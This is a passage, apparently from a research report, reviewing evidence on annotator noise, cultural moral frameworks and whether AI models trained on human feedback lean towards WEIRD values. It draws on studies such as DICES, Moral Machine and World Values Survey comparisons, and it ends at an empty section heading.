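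This is good evidence that English and American raters have similar tendencies, and it fits D3CODE, which also found no significant difference between Western Europe and North America. It is little evidence about anyone else, because all other nationalities together supplied about 7% of the ratings. Taubenfeld and colleagues call for raters from more places. Averages over many dilemmas can also hide disagreement, because two groups could each choose the empathetic action 42% of the time but in different dilemmas.

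### Noise that looks like culture

Careless answers can create what looks like a cultural difference. Suppose that careful people in two countries both rate a prompt's harmfulness at 80 out of 100 on average, but that 30% of the annotators in the second country answer at random and average 50. The second country's average falls to 71, and it appears more tolerant of harm. Careless answers can also make a real difference look smaller. If careful people in the two countries average 80 and 60, and 30% of annotators in both answer at random, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

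The comparison of India and the United States in DICES is hard to interpret for this reason. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had people answer 24 safety questions about each conversation. On average, two American raters gave different answers to about one of the 24 questions, while two Indian raters differed on more than two. The Indian raters may have held more varied views, or some may have paid less attention. Recruitment may also matter, since Indians from one of the two recruitment pools disagreed among themselves about as much as Americans from the other. Of the 19 people who took part in both rounds, four months apart, 11 contradicted themselves at least ten times. Ten contradictions are few among thousands of answers, but one person had 3,199.

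CREHate has a similar problem. Singapore's labels differed most from the other countries', and its annotators also agreed least with one another. They were the only group recruited through the platform Tictag. Singapore is a multi-ethnic country where people may well disagree about hate speech, but less careful annotators would have produced the same pattern.

Small samples can mislead in the same way. Santy and colleagues averaged the ratings of everyday behaviour within each cultural zone and correlated them with the labels in the original dataset. The correlation was 0.76 for English-speaking countries and 0.54 for the African-Islamic zone. However, each action received about 28 ratings from English-speaking volunteers and only about one from the African-Islamic zone, and one person's opinion is a poor guide to a group's average. The agreement among the English-speaking volunteers implies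 that roughly half of the variation in single ratings comes from the person rather than the action. If the same is true elsewhere, a zone with the same average views as the English speakers but only one rating per action would have a correlation of about 0.55. Yet the correlation for the Confucian zone was 0.75 with fewer than two ratings per action, so a small sample does not always produce a low correlation. The African-Islamic figure may reflect different values, too few volunteers, or both.

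### Answers without preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotations do not express a preference at all. They draw on sixty years of research showing that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot that can change with the wording of the question. In the PRISM data, one annotator rated the same exchange three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello" and the assistant had offered to help.

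Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time, but this figure comes from only three pairs.

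When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would flip if the same number of annotators were dropped at random. Small panels change their verdicts easily, and CREHate's random panels disagreed on 19% of posts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half, which is harder to attribute to chance. But they were not necessarily more careful. Someone who rates almost every prompt 100 will look very consistent, so dropping inconsistent annotators may favour strict ones.

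Demographic traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. If this also holds across countries, careless answers will mostly hide cultural differences, because they dilute every group's views about equally. The DICES results suggest it may not hold when countries or recruitment pools differ.

The most direct way to check whether carelessness explains a gap between countries is to repeat some items for annotators in every country. Researchers can then estimate how much of each country's variation comes from people contradicting themselves, and compare the countries again after allowing for it. If the gap disappears, carelessness probably produced it, and if it widens, carelessness had made it look smaller.

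When a study has not repeated any items, agreement within groups is an easier way to test whether people share an outlook or are answering at random. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders. Random answers lower both figures, whereas a shared outlook raises the first above the second. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle people's demographic labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce a ratio at least as high. In D3CODE, the ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.31 for North America, both clearly higher than chance would explain. It was 1.00 for the Asian group, so that group's low scores did not come with a distinctive shared view of which comments were offensive. Agreement was weak even within regions, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where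 1 is perfect agreement.

Both checks miss stable differences in how people understand the task. For example, one annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean comforting. Researchers can find such cases by matching people from two countries on overall strictness, looking for items the two groups still rate differently, and asking people how they understood those items.

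Working conditions could also affect the judgments of a whole pool of annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress may push many annotators' choices in the same direction, though they have not yet tested this. If all of a company's Kenyan annotators worked for one harsh contractor, the effects of exhaustion could be mistaken for Kenyan values. Hiring through at least two contractors in each country would help distinguish these effects from cultural differences.

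## Which moral frameworks are under-represented?

No AI developer appears to have published a count of the moral outlooks behind its preference data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's surveys of their annotators covered age, education and ethnicity, but not religion or moral beliefs. Critics who say that a moral framework is under-represented are therefore inferring it from two things that researchers have measured: who the annotators were, and how moral judgements vary between populations. The inference is fairly strong for religious outlooks. It is much weaker for philosophical traditions such as Ubuntu or Confucianism, because the surveys do not record who holds them. (Researchers have also tested finished models, which PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes as underestimating the moral concerns of non-Western cultures, but such tests do not reveal how much the annotators contributed.)

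### Autonomy, community and divinity

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists treated moral growth as growth towards autonomy. On Lawrence Kohlberg's influential scale, people begin by fearing punishment, then reason from the expectations of their community, and at the top level work out principles of rights and justice for themselves. Someone who defended a decision by citing a duty to their parents would tend to score lower than someone who cited rights.

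The anthropologist Richard Shweder used interviews to challenge Kohlberg's scale of moral development. His 1980s essay *Culture and moral development* compares Brahman and "Untouchable" families in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar with Judeo-Christian families in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood of Chicago. Brahmans in Bhubaneswar considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because they thought it broke rules about the pollution that death brings. Kohlberg's scale has no obvious place for this reason, which concerns neither rights nor harm to another person.

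Shweder and the psychologist Lene Jensen went on to sort moral reasons into three kinds, which Jensen (2011) defines in *The Cultural Development of Three Fundamental Moral Ethics*. In the ethic of autonomy, people are individuals with needs, desires and rights, and their choices should be restricted mainly to protect other individuals. In the ethic of community, people are members of families, schools and nations, whose roles carry duties. In the ethic of divinity, people are spiritual beings who should follow divine or natural law and come closer to what is pure.

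On the question about the job abroad, answer A follows the ethic of autonomy and answer B the ethic of community. Neither suggests praying over the decision or asking what God wants. An annotator who reasons that way has no answer that reflects their reasoning, so the ethic of divinity can be missing from preference data even when religious people are in the pool.

Jensen interviewed 80 religiously liberal and conservative adults in India and the United States about issues such as divorce and suicide during a terminal illness. In both countries, conservatives appealed more to divinity and liberals more to autonomy, while the two groups used the ethic of community about equally. A conservative Hindu and a conservative American both argued that only God should end a life, while liberals in both countries talked about pain. Jensen found few differences between Indian and American liberals, or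 between Indian and American conservatives, although a sample of 80 people in four groups could easily miss modest ones.

If Jensen is right, religious outlook predicts whose moral reasoning is missing better than nationality does. Anthropic's early annotators came mostly from Mechanical Turk, whose workers are less religious than the general population, so the ethic of divinity was probably uncommon among them even by American standards.

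### Six foundations, and two kinds of fairness

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory, which divides morality more finely. It began with five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Much of the early data from the original questionnaire came from people who had found an English-language academic website, and later researchers concluded that scores from different countries were not comparable.

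*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced the questionnaire and split fairness into equality and proportionality, after critics pointed out that people mean different things by the word. If two sisters inherit their mother's house and one of them nursed her for ten years, equality gives them half each, while proportionality gives the carer more, and either sister can call her version fair. People answering the old questionnaire rated how much it mattered "whether or not some people were treated differently from others", which does not distinguish the two.

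The data supported treating equality and proportionality as separate values. On average, people's scores on one only weakly predicted their scores on the other. The mean correlation across 19 countries was 0.21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. An instruction to prefer the "fairer" answer therefore leaves annotators to decide which kind of fairness it means.

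The main study covered 3,902 people, about 205 from each country, in samples that roughly matched the national population by age, gender and politics. They rated how well 50 statements described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the researchers kept 36 of these for the final questionnaire. The authority statements included "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue", and several of the purity statements were about chastity. These are the averages for seven of the countries:

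| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Peru | 3.62 | 2.63 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.81 | 3.00 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
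| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |

People in countries culturally farther from the United States tended to score higher on every foundation, including care. This fits poorly with the common idea that Westerners care about individuals and everyone else cares about groups. The correlation with cultural distance was weak for five of the foundations (0.15 to 0.25) and stronger for purity (0.43).

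For preference data, the gaps between scores in each row are probably more informative than the scores themselves, because annotators have to choose when values conflict. The average Irish respondent scored half a point higher on care than on authority, while the average Mexican respondent scored slightly higher on authority. Purity scores were 1.5 points lower than care scores in Ireland but only 0.19 lower in Egypt. People in some countries may not see care and authority as competing values. In American data, scores on care and equality form one cluster and scores on the other four foundations form another. Of the 19 countries, only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had two clusters, and in Peru equality was paired with purity.

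Purity shows the largest differences, but the questionnaire measures it less consistently than any other foundation. When Atari and colleagues checked whether equally purity-minded people in different countries would give the same answers, they found that about 40% of the items' baseline values varied, well above the 25% that statisticians treat as acceptable. They advise caution in comparing national averages on purity. This inconsistency can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between Ireland and Egypt, but smaller gaps may reflect differences in translation more than differences in morals.

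These scores allow a rough estimate of how much an annotator pool's religious make-up matters. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. A pool half Christian and half non-religious would average 2.83, and one with equal numbers from all three groups would average 3.20. That difference of 0.37 is a little under half the typical spread between individuals in one country. Most of the Muslims lived in four Arab countries, so the figures mix religion with nationality, and a questionnaire score does not show which of two answers an annotator would choose. Still, this is about as close as the published evidence comes to measuring the under-representation of a moral outlook.

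The samples under-represent less educated people. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) quotes the researchers' warning that their respondents were "educated enough to complete the surveys online". The six foundations may also be an incomplete list. In *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists*, Feder (2025) doubts that such schemes cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies, and starts instead from traditional lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment.

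### Accidents and runaway cars

Western law and common sense treat a deliberate wrong as much worse than an accident. To find out whether this is universal, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or gardeners, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. The stories concerned a theft, a blow, the poisoning of a village well and the breaking of a food taboo. The researchers varied whether the character acted deliberately or by accident, and whether the character had a motive or a reason not to do it.

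Across all ten societies, the odds of a one-step harsher judgement were about five times as high when an act was intentional. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans made little or no distinction between poisoning a well deliberately and doing so by accident, even though people in every society considered it one of the worst acts. In parts of the Pacific that include Yasawa, people consider it improper to speculate about others' reasons.

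Some judgements were much more widely shared. People in every society largely excused someone who struck an attacker, or who struck a person to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society excused a man who hit a weak person in the sincere belief that it would toughen that person up.

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber complained of many serious weaknesses in the study's theory and methods. Each person heard four stories, so only about 16 people in each society judged, for example, the theft with high intent. That sample is enough to detect the large contrast between Los Angeles and Yasawa, but not to rank the societies in between.

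Hadza and Himba villagers are almost certainly absent from commercial annotator pools. Suppose a user has accidentally let a fire spread to a neighbour's field and asks what to do. An annotator in Los Angeles might favour an answer that begins with "It wasn't your fault." A Yasawan might care more about whether the answer includes advice to replace the crop. Barrett and colleagues did not test advice, so this is a guess, but researchers could check it cheaply.

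On the Moral Machine website, which opened in 2016, visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

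The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants by their preferences. North America fell into a Western cluster with much of Europe. An Eastern cluster included Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern cluster combined Latin America with France and some territories with French ties. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. It was also weaker in collectivist countries, a difference the researchers connect with respect for older people. Participants' choices tended to differ more from Americans' choices in countries farther from the United States on the cultural-distance scale of Muthukrishna and colleagues (correlation of 0.49).

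Similar choices can come from different moralities, as in the Eastern cluster, where few Saudis and Japanese would give the same reason for respecting the old. Awad and colleagues say that their volunteers probably resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy population. The experiment therefore misses much the same people as AI feedback does.

The scenarios also never put the visitor's relatives in the road. The researchers had found in earlier work that family ties made little difference to this kind of dilemma. But in several moral traditions, what you owe people depends first on their relationship to you, and a test without relatives cannot detect this.

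### An ailing parent in six traditions

To see how such traditions would judge an AI model's answers, suppose a user's mother has dementia and can no longer be left alone. She once made the user promise never to put her in a home. The user works full time and is worn out, and the nearest relative is a brother two hours away. The user asks whether to move her into care.

The model produces two candidate answers. The care-home answer tells the user that protecting their own health is legitimate and that a promise made before the illness cannot settle the matter, and it helps them compare homes. The family answer assumes that the mother should stay with her family as long as this is safe. It suggests gathering the relatives to divide the work, paying for help, and treating a care home as a last resort.

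**Ubuntu**, a term from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, starts from the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher in South Africa, has developed it into the principle that right actions honour relationships in which people share a way of life and care about one another's good. This favours the family answer, especially the meeting of relatives, although the relatives also owe the exhausted user care. African philosophers disagree about how far the community comes before the individual. Ifeanyi Menkiti, from Nigeria, held that people become persons gradually, as the community incorporates them, so an elder is more fully a person than a child. Kwame Gyekye, from Ghana, replied that individuals have rights and can question what their community expects, which gives the user firmer grounds for saying no. Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi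 argue that ubuntu suited small, close-knit communities and is now outdated.

In **Confucian role ethics**, as Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont describe it, no self exists before its roles. Being their mother's child is part of who the user is, and the question is how to be a good one in this situation. In the *Analects*, Confucius complained that people called it filial to feed their parents when they also fed their dogs and horses, and he said the difference lay in respect. Most Confucians would choose the family answer, but by this standard a resentful child at home can fail as badly as a cold institution. The promise does not settle the question either, because the early Confucian Xunzi taught that a filial son disobeys orders that would endanger his parents. Other scholars read Confucius as a theorist of virtues, not roles. In China, Liu Qingping has argued that putting family first breeds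 corruption, while Guo Qiyong has defended the practice.

**Buddhist ethics** begins with suffering and its roots in craving, hatred and delusion. In the early discourses, the Buddha identifies karma with intention, so the morality of moving the mother depends heavily on the user's reasons. He also says that a child who carried both parents on their shoulders for a hundred years would not have repaid them, and he lists supporting one's parents among a householder's duties. These teachings favor keeping her with the family, but moving her could also be right if the user acts out of compassion because she is frightened and keeps wandering into traffic. Modern interpreters disagree about what kind of theory this is. Damien Keown compares it to Aristotle's ethics of character, while Charles Goodman reads it as a form of consequentialism. Some Mahayana texts allow a sufficiently compassionate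 person to break a precept to prevent suffering, which Theravada commentators generally do not accept.

**Islamic ethics** starts from God's guidance. Sunni jurists traditionally derive a ruling from the Qur'an, the example of the Prophet, scholarly consensus and analogy, and place the act on a scale from obligatory to forbidden. The Qur'an commands kindness to parents and forbids even a word of impatience to them in old age, so caring for the mother is an obligation, which strongly favours care by her family. Jurists also make allowances for hardship and necessity, and many would permit a care home if the family could not keep her safe, provided that her children kept visiting and supporting her. In an old dispute, the Mu'tazilites held that reason can discover right and wrong without revelation, and the Ash'arites denied it. Modern scholars disagree about how much weight to give the law's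 broader purposes, such as protecting life, when they seem to conflict with the wording of a text.

**Hindu dharma** includes duties everyone shares, such as truthfulness and avoiding violence, and duties that depend on a person's place and stage of life. According to the classical law books, its sources are the Vedas, later texts, the conduct of good people and one's own conscience. One of the Upanishads tells students to treat their mother and father as gods, which supports having ageing parents live with their children. Yet the *Laws of Manu* describe an ageing householder who leaves home for the forest once he has grandchildren, so growing old in a child's house is not the only ideal. The sharpest dispute is about caste. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution, rejected the law books because they assign duties by birth. The philosopher Bimal Krishna Matilal stressed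 that the epics are full of dilemmas in which every choice violates some duty.

**Indigenous ethics** covers the thought of thousands of peoples, many of whom place duties to land and kin at the centre. Mary Graham, an Aboriginal Australian philosopher, sums up her people's outlook in two precepts: the land is the law, and you are not alone in the world. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, writes of mutual responsibilities among people, other living things and places. On such views the home's location matters, because a facility far from the mother's country would cut her off from places she has duties to, and cut younger relatives off from an elder who teaches them. The family answer is better, but neither answer mentions land. Emma LaRocque, a Métis scholar, cautions against romantic accounts of tradition and has criticised justice programmes in which supposedly traditional ideals of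 healing served offenders better than the victims of violence.

All six traditions favor the family answer, but the contrast with the West is not simple. Many Catholics would choose it too, and a follower of Kant would take the promise very seriously. Critics within these traditions also point out that "the family" often means a daughter or daughter-in-law, who does the work whatever the relatives decide at their meeting.

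### What the labels leave out

Many labelling instructions essentially ask for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. Both answers are polite, accurate and safe, so the choice depends mostly on which is more helpful. OpenAI's rule for borderline cases is to choose the answer one would want from a customer assistant. If the instructions add this rule, the user is the customer, which favours the care-home answer. The honesty criterion does not help the mother, because it applies to what the assistant tells the user, not to what the user promised her.

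Each tradition raises at least one consideration with no clear place under the three labels:

| Consideration | Tradition | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the relatives decide together | Ubuntu | Helpful, if it extends to people other than the user |
| Whether the child gives care with respect | Confucian | None |
| The motive for moving her | Buddhist | None |
| Whether God has made her care obligatory | Islamic | Honest, which may count against the answer |
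| What her stage of life and the child's require | Hindu | None |
| Her distance from her land and kin | Indigenous | Harmless, if separation counts as a harm |

The Islamic case is the hardest for people who write such rubrics. An annotator checking for honesty may mark down an answer for stating as fact that God requires the user to care for their mother. That is reasonable if the user's religion is unknown, but the care-home answer also states as fact that the user's own health is a legitimate reason for choosing a care home, and few annotators would ask for evidence of that.

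One argument for short rubrics is that broad words leave room for judgement. Anthropic let its early crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, and one of them could have decided that the most helpful answer was the one that kept a family together. If users mention that they are Muslim, an answer that addresses their religious duty is more helpful. A rubric that listed every tradition's concerns would be unworkable, and annotators would apply most of it badly.

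Even with a better rubric, preference data would record only the choice, not the reason for it. A Confucian and a Muslim who both pick the family answer leave identical records. Their choices might differ if the details changed, for example if the mother herself asked to move into a home, but a reward model trained only on the original prompt has no way to predict how.

The Moral Machine's designers randomly varied several features of each accident and worked out how much each one mattered. A developer could do the same with this prompt. Four details with two forms each (the mother's present wish, the distance to the home, the user's health and the brother's willingness to help) would make 16 versions. If annotators who follow different traditions judged all of them, their choices would directly show which details change each group's verdict, which critics now mostly infer.

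### Rules that nearly everyone shares

The best evidence against large moral differences comes from anthropologists' records. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. They searched descriptions of 60 societies, which scholars had selected to represent the range of human cultures, and found 962 observations of moral attitudes to these behaviours, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a show of dominance, though seven other passages showed that they valued property too.

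| Behaviour | Share of the 60 societies with evidence of approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours, or taking revenge | 72% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% |
| Bravery | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods | 15% |

The low figures do not mean disapproval. Curry and colleagues found more of the seven rules in societies that anthropologists had written more about, so many of the gaps probably reflect thin records. Another reason fairness scored low is that the team counted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise for sharing.

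Two of the three people who coded the passages also wrote the study, and a mere mention of "family loyalty" counted as approval. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which a theory of cooperation explains poorly. These subjects are central to the ethic of divinity, so the agreement found in the study is partly a result of what the researchers chose to look for.

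Even so, the finding makes it unlikely that annotators from a narrow pool lack a whole value that the rest of humanity holds, which is the crudest version of the complaint about AI feedback. For example, the study's list of ways to help family includes "caring for a frail relative", and hardly any annotator, in Ohio or Dhaka, would reward an answer that told the user to abandon their mother.

Societies that share moral values may still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could not measure ranking, but they had the impression that some societies put family before the group while others put the group first, and that some insist on revenge where others prioritise the group's unity. An annotator who compares two decent answers is mostly ranking values, because both answers usually respect all of them to some degree. For example, if a user asks about care for their mother, an answer that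 recommends a care home and one that recommends care by the family both value the mother and the user. Preference data can therefore lean heavily towards one population's priorities even if nearly all societies share the same moral rules.

### Traditions are not populations

Recruiting a Japanese annotator to supply Confucian ethics and a Nigerian to supply Ubuntu would be a mistake, because nationality does not reliably indicate a person's moral framework. Japan had the lowest authority score of the 19 countries in Atari and colleagues' study. Japanese respondents gave low ratings to nearly everything, which may reflect a reluctance to choose the top of the scale, but the gap between their care and authority scores was 0.36, the same as New Zealand's. Ubuntu is a southern African idea, and a Nigerian annotator may be a Pentecostal Christian or a Muslim who has never used the word.

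The philosophers Metz, Ames and Whyte write for other scholars and don't speak for ordinary believers either, who may hold a simpler view, a stricter one, or pieces of several traditions at once. Developers can use the philosophers' work to decide which considerations to include in candidate answers and test prompts, but not to estimate how many people would choose the family answer.

It would be more reliable to ask annotators, with their consent, about their religion and moral outlook. Atari and colleagues' questionnaire has only 36 items. The results might change whom companies recruit. Judging by Jensen's interviews, a company that wanted more of the ethic of divinity in its data could do better with churchgoers in Alabama than with secular programmers in Delhi.

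## Do finished AI models lean towards WEIRD values, and is feedback the cause?

The third claim, that the resulting models are Western, needs its own evidence, because a model's answers depend on much more than who rated them. Researchers have mostly tested the claim by giving models questionnaires written for people, and the models' answers are usually closest to the values of rich Western countries. It is much less clear how much of this lean comes from annotators.

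### A model as the sixty-sixth country

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) treated a GPT model from OpenAI as one more country in the World Values Survey. It compared 1,000 of the model's answers to each question with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The 1,000 samples show how consistently the model gives an answer, not how opinion divides in a population. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

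In the main test, the researchers scored how closely the model resembled each country by correlating the model's answers with the average answers of people there across all 262 survey variables. Countries culturally further from the United States, on the scale of Muthukrishna and colleagues, tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.70 across the 49 countries with data, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in the scores.

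Resemblance to the model also rose with national income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index (correlation of 0.85 for each), so the lean may be towards rich countries as much as Western ones. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tried to separate the two by scoring 64 countries and territories on each letter of WEIRD and comparing their residents' answers with those of GPT-3.5 Instruct. Only "Western" and "rich" predicted closeness to the model once the other letters were taken into account, and "rich" was the stronger predictor. The model matched East Asia and Russia fairly well.

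Atari and colleagues also ran two tests that did not ask about values. In one, the triad task, people see three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and say which two belong together. They can pair hair with beard because both are in the same category, or hair with shampoo because they are used together. People in WEIRD societies choose the category pair more often than others do. Over 1,100 runs with 20 triads, the model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human data came from visitors to a research website, so the comparison leaves out people who are offline.

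In the other test, the researchers asked the model for ten ways an average person might complete a sentence beginning "I am". It mostly listed personal characteristics, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do, whereas people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles. This shows what the model treats as a typical person, which could matter more to a user than the model's opinions. An assistant that treats the user as an individual separate from family and social roles will probably give answer A to the question about the job abroad.

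Although the model was closest to WEIRD countries, it was an outlier among all the nations on two of the main dimensions along which the survey answers varied.

### Newer models

The model in that study is long obsolete. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports from an interview with Atari that the team repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results barely changed. The article gives no figures for this follow-up.

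In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models the ten questions that researchers use to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four small Chinese models and one built for Arabic speakers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including the four Chinese models, all landed in its self-expression half. They were scattered along the other axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, and four were more traditional than the average country. The models therefore share a lean towards self-expression, but not towards everything that distinguishes Western Europe.

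*The Economist* tested 25 leading models and got a similar result. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor who summarised the test, most of the models were in the self-expression half but far apart from one another. The company that made a model was a poor guide to its position. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had almost identical positions, while DeepSeek R1 was far from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

In *UnWEIRDing LLM Entity Recommendations*, Kumar and Mhatre (2025) asked models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to name three examples of each of 44 kinds of thing, rather than answer opinion questions. With no further guidance, the examples were 79.8% WEIRD on average. This fell to 52.5% when the prompt asked for diverse examples and told the model to think about how to avoid bias. For products, it fell only from 100% to 90%. But companies in rich countries make many of the world's best-known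 products, so the product lists partly reflect what is famous.

Developers have since released stronger models that these tests do not cover. But the lean has appeared in models from several countries over several years, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one early GPT model.

### Can a questionnaire measure a model's values?

Models' answers to surveys can shift so much with the wording or format that some researchers doubt they reflect any stable outlook. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models 180 survey questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' average answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

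They also tested behaviour in a mock hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters into pairs with contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated their preference between the candidates. Asking for a reason before the rating significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach also changed them on three, though not the same three. Testing only one version of the task could have led to a confident but wrong conclusion about the models' preferences.

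They also tested a published claim that GPT-4o values the lives of people from some countries above others. The original researchers had made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral one, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

Researchers disagree about what such a result means. Khan and colleagues conclude that forced choices largely create the preferences they seem to reveal. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the opposite concern, that models often give neutral or cautious answers to direct questions, which hides their leanings. It turns survey items into dilemmas with two options, so that a question about the importance of religion, for example, becomes a decision about workplace policy. In a test with people, direct survey answers predicted choices in the dilemmas for most of the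 values tested. This supports the use of the dilemmas, but it does not show that a model's choices predict what it will tell a user.

Both sides may be right about different uses. Someone who asks an assistant whose life matters more will get the neutral answer. But when someone asks whether to take a job abroad, the assistant has to emphasise something, and its neutral answers on a questionnaire reveal little about what it will emphasise.

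Nguyen and Ahmad measured the instability for each question. They added the variation in a model's answers across repeated runs to the variation across 30 rewordings of the prompt, then divided the sum by the spread between the 12 models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 42% of the combinations of model and question, so in those cases the noise exceeded the differences between models. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of 29 rewordings.

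This seriously weakens any claim that one model is more Western than another. It matters less for the claim that models in general lean one way, because the ratio compares models with each other and not with countries. If all 12 models gave nearly the same extreme answer, the spread between them would be tiny and the ratio could be very high, even though the lean would be obvious. On average, both the friendly and the combative prompts strengthened the lean, moving the models further towards self-expression and secular values.

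Researchers can also correct for option order simply by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. Refusals are harder to deal with. Llama 3.1-8B did not answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and the Arabic model did not answer the one on national pride. These questions separate countries especially well, so leaving them out makes the comparison less informative.

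The language of the questions may matter too, and Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that changing the language can strongly steer models towards the opinions of particular countries, which seems to conflict with Atari's result for Spanish. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two results. The model they tested gave different moral judgements in different languages, but this variation did not preserve the differences between countries, and its judgements still matched WEIRD countries best. Spanish is also an easier test than Urdu or Amharic would be, since many Spanish speakers live in countries culturally close to the United States.

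Models also do poorly when researchers tell them to answer as people from a given country. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the answers for all countries clustered near the middle of the scales. Khan and colleagues found that even with an optimised prompt, models' answers were on average almost twice as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. A model can therefore lean towards Western values by default and still portray Westerners inaccurately.

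Open-ended questions avoid some of these problems, because they resemble what users type. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, took 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, from the prompts that people wrote for the PRISM project. They sampled five free-text answers to each question and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 92%. The method shows how a model's stance changes during training, but not which country the model resembles, because no national samples have answered the same questions in the same way.

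A stronger test of whether models lean towards WEIRD values would combine the two approaches. Researchers could collect models' full answers to ordinary requests for advice, then ask people in many countries whether a sensible person there would give each answer. Until then, the lean is well established for survey answers but only plausible for everyday advice.

### Before and after feedback

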